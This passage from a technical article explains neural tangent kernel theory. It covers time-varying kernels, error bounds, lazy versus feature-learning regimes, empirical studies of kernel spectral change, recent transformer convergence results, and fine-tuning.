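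The integral of K is A + B in either order, so a formula that uses only the integral gives the same result for both orders. That result is wrong in both cases, since exp(-(A + B)) would shrink the error to about 0.05. The formula effectively applies A and B at the same time, and together they correct the error in every direction. When they are applied one after the other, each leaves part of the error uncorrected. Real kernels change smoothly rather than in jumps, but the same problem arises whenever the matrices at different times do not commute, meaning that AB differs from BA.

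One guarantee survives. The squared error changes at the rate -2rᵀK(t)r, which is at most -2λ_min(t)‖r‖², where λ_min(t) is the smallest eigenvalue of K(t). Therefore

‖r(t)‖ ≤ exp(-∫₀ᵗ λ_min(s) ds) ‖r(0)‖.

The bound must use the smallest eigenvalue at each moment, integrated over time. In the example, both matrices are singular, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee of progress. Using the smallest eigenvalue of the integrated matrix A + B, which is about 2.9, would guarantee far too much progress.

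If the kernel changes only a little, the fixed-kernel solution is still approximately right. Suppose K(t) never differs from K(0) by more than ε, in the sense that the difference stretches no unit vector to a length above ε, and that no eigenvalue of K(t) ever falls below λ. Let g be the gap between the actual residual and the fixed-kernel prediction. Subtracting the two equations gives

dg/dt = -K(t)g - (K(t) - K(0)) exp(-K(0)t) r(0).

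The second term creates the gap and the first shrinks it. Integrating gives ‖g(t)‖ ≤ εt exp(-λt) ‖r(0)‖. This bound is largest at t = 1/λ, where it equals about 0.37(ε/λ)‖r(0)‖. The gap eventually closes because both residuals go to zero.

How closely the network follows the fixed-kernel solution therefore depends on how much the kernel changes relative to its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. This helps explain why agreement gets worse with more data. Adding examples gives the kernel matrix more entries that can change, while λ_min can only fall or stay the same.

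### A network whose kernel grows with its output

The two-weight network u = ab, with input 1 and a single target y, shows what a changing kernel can do when the change is large. If the weights start out equal and positive, they stay equal, so u = a² and K = a² + b² = 2u. The equation for the output becomes

du/dt = 2u(y - u).

This is the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth. Its solution from an initial output u_0 is

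u(t) = y / (1 + (y/u_0 - 1) exp(-2yt)).

If u_0 is small, the output follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly at first because K is small, speeds up as K grows, and finally approaches y at the rate 2y. With K fixed at its initial value 2u_0, the output would be y - (y - u_0) exp(-2u_0 t), which is steepest at the start. The table compares the two for a target of 1.

| Initial output | K at the start | K at the end | Time to reach 0.99 | Same, with K fixed |
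|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 4.6 | 230 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.28 |

Starting from 0.01, the fixed-kernel prediction is too slow by a factor of 50. Starting from 0.9, it is off by about 7%.

The growth of the kernel also makes the speed of learning depend on the target. Two separate copies of the network that start at 0.01, one with a target of 2 and the other with a target of 0.5, have equal kernels at the start, so the fixed-kernel solution predicts that both will reach half their targets at about t = 34. The first actually gets there at t = 1.3 and the second at t = 3.9. With a fixed kernel, the targets determine how much error lies along each eigen-direction, but not how fast that direction converges. Here, training toward the larger target produces a larger kernel, so that copy learns faster.

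### Lazy training without width

The same small network can have a nearly constant kernel if its output has a different scale. Start with a = b = 1, and define the output as f = α(ab - 1), where α is a positive constant. The output is zero at the start whatever α is. Let the target be 1, and divide the learning rate by α² so that the speed of training stays comparable. The kernel, including this factor, is then

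K = 2(1 + f/α).

It starts at 2 and ends at 2(1 + 1/α). With α = 1 it doubles, with α = 10 it grows by 10%, and with α = 100 it grows by 1%. The weights end at 1.41, 1.05 and 1.005 respectively. When α is large, a tiny movement of the weights produces the required change in the output, so training finishes before the gradients have changed much.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed that scaling up the output keeps differentiable models in general near their linearized models, without requiring a large width. This follows from the condition given in the section on the exact solution, which compares the initial error times the rate at which the gradients change with a quarter of the smallest eigenvalue of K. Multiplying the output by α multiplies the gradients' rate of change by α and the eigenvalues by α². If the initial output is zero, the initial error stays the same, so the condition becomes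 α times easier to meet. If the initial output is not zero, scaling also increases the initial error, which can cancel the advantage.

Wide networks are lazy for the same reason. The usual tangent-kernel scaling divides the sum over m hidden units by √m. Dividing by m instead gives the mean-field scaling, in which the weights can move substantially at any width, so the network learns features. The tangent-kernel output is √m times the mean-field output, so α increases with width. Halverson makes the choice explicit by dividing the output by a constant γ_0 and multiplying the learning rate by γ_0², which is the same construction with γ_0 = 1/α. The powers of the width can then be chosen so that the hidden features change by a finite amount even in the infinite-width limit.

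Laziness can therefore result from a choice of scale rather than from the data. For this reason, Chizat and colleagues doubted that laziness explains the success of deep learning, and they reported that convolutional networks for images performed worse when trained in the lazy regime.

### Do today's networks train this way?

Halverson objects that in the fixed-kernel limit, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects how its outputs change, and that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning." Lee and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite from their 2019 experiments, suggesting that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate near the linearized regime, though they noted that some layers of modern networks may be far from it. In the comparisons they cite, infinitely wide networks matched or beat finite ones for many fully connected architectures, but did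 worse for convolutional networks without pooling.

Both views can be right about different training runs of the same network. Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, trained a two-layer tanh network with 1,500 hidden units on 2,000 examples with 1,000 input dimensions. These proportions are closer to practice than a width far greater than the number of examples. The targets were mainly a nonlinear function of a single direction in the input space, plus noise. Only the optimizer and the learning rate differed between runs.

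| Training method | Learning rate | Change in the kernel's spectrum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | almost none | 0.364 |
| Mini-batches | 0.1 | almost none | 0.369 |
| Mini-batches | 22 | one large new eigenvalue | 0.238 |
| Adam | 0.092 | many large eigenvalues | 0.211 |
| Fixed initial kernel | – | none | 0.319 |

The runs whose spectra changed had the lowest test errors. With the large learning rate, the eigenvector of the new eigenvalue lined up with the structure of the target function, which indicates that the network had learned the relevant direction. The network trained with a small learning rate did somewhat worse than the fixed-kernel predictor, even though its spectrum hardly changed.

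A kernel can change without altering the overall distribution of its eigenvalues, because its eigenvectors can rotate or a few eigenvalues can move. Wang and colleagues prove that, under gradient descent with small steps, the total change in the kernel matrix stays below a constant as the width, the input dimension and the number of examples grow together. This change is too small to affect the bulk of the spectrum. But the smallest eigenvalue is also of constant size in their setting, so the ratio ε/λ from the earlier bound need not be small, and they leave open whether the network is still in the lazy regime.

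The 300-layer network of Hayou and colleagues, described earlier, learned MNIST well even though its fixed kernel was useless for prediction. But in the diffusion model of Urfin and colleagues, the two groups of eigenvalues persisted even though the kernel changed. A fixed-kernel analysis can therefore correctly predict the order in which a network learns things but get the details of the path wrong.

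Recent theory for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, uses the tangent kernel without assuming that it stays fixed. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) studies a limit with infinitely many attention layers and attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input. The paper uses the mean-field scaling, which lets the parameters move and the kernel change. It proves that gradient flow reaches a global minimum exponentially fast if, at the start, the part of the kernel that comes from the attention layers' value matrices is positive and the loss is small enough.

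The positivity condition plays the same role as the assumption in the two-layer case that no two inputs are parallel. Each training input is a collection of vectors called tokens. Each input defines a function of q, the logarithm of the average of exp(q·y) over its tokens y. The kernel is positive exactly when no nontrivial combination of these functions equals a linear function plus a constant. This is almost always true for tokens drawn at random from a smooth distribution. The theorem applies to an idealized transformer with a fixed key matrix and an extra bias in the attention formula. It also places a condition on the initial loss, so it may not apply to training from an arbitrary random start.

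*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures Beyond the NTK* (2026) drops the requirement of a small initial loss and covers a wide range of architectures. Making only one block near the output wide enough can satisfy its width condition, and the learning rate does not have to shrink as the network widens. But its conclusion is weaker, because it shows only that training arrives near a point where the gradient is zero, and the error there could still be large.

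Fine-tuning is a more favorable case for the fixed kernel. It starts from a model already trained on a large data set and continues training on a smaller one for a specific task. If the pretrained model is already nearly right, the initial error is small and the parameters do not have to move far. In the two-weight network, starting at an output of 0.9 instead of 0.01 reduces the kernel's growth from a hundredfold to 11%. The kernel at the start of fine-tuning also reflects the features learned in pretraining, so even a fixed kernel uses learned features rather than random ones.

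In 2023, Malladi and colleagues tested this idea on 14 language tasks, with few training examples for each. They found that the pretrained model's kernel often described fine-tuning well when they phrased the task as predicting a missing word. This agrees with the condition for lazy training, because a missing-word prompt uses the model's existing output layer. Adding a new, randomly initialized output layer makes the model start with a large error, however good its features are.

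The fixed-kernel solution can be a poor approximation even when the parameters move very little relative to their norm, because in a large model such a small move can still change the kernel substantially along directions with small eigenvalues. Fine-tuning also usually uses Adam, whose preconditioner changes during training and so alters the effective kernel even when the gradients of the outputs stay the same. A direct check is to compute K on a few hundred examples before and after fine-tuning and compare the change with the eigenvalues of the directions that matter for the task.
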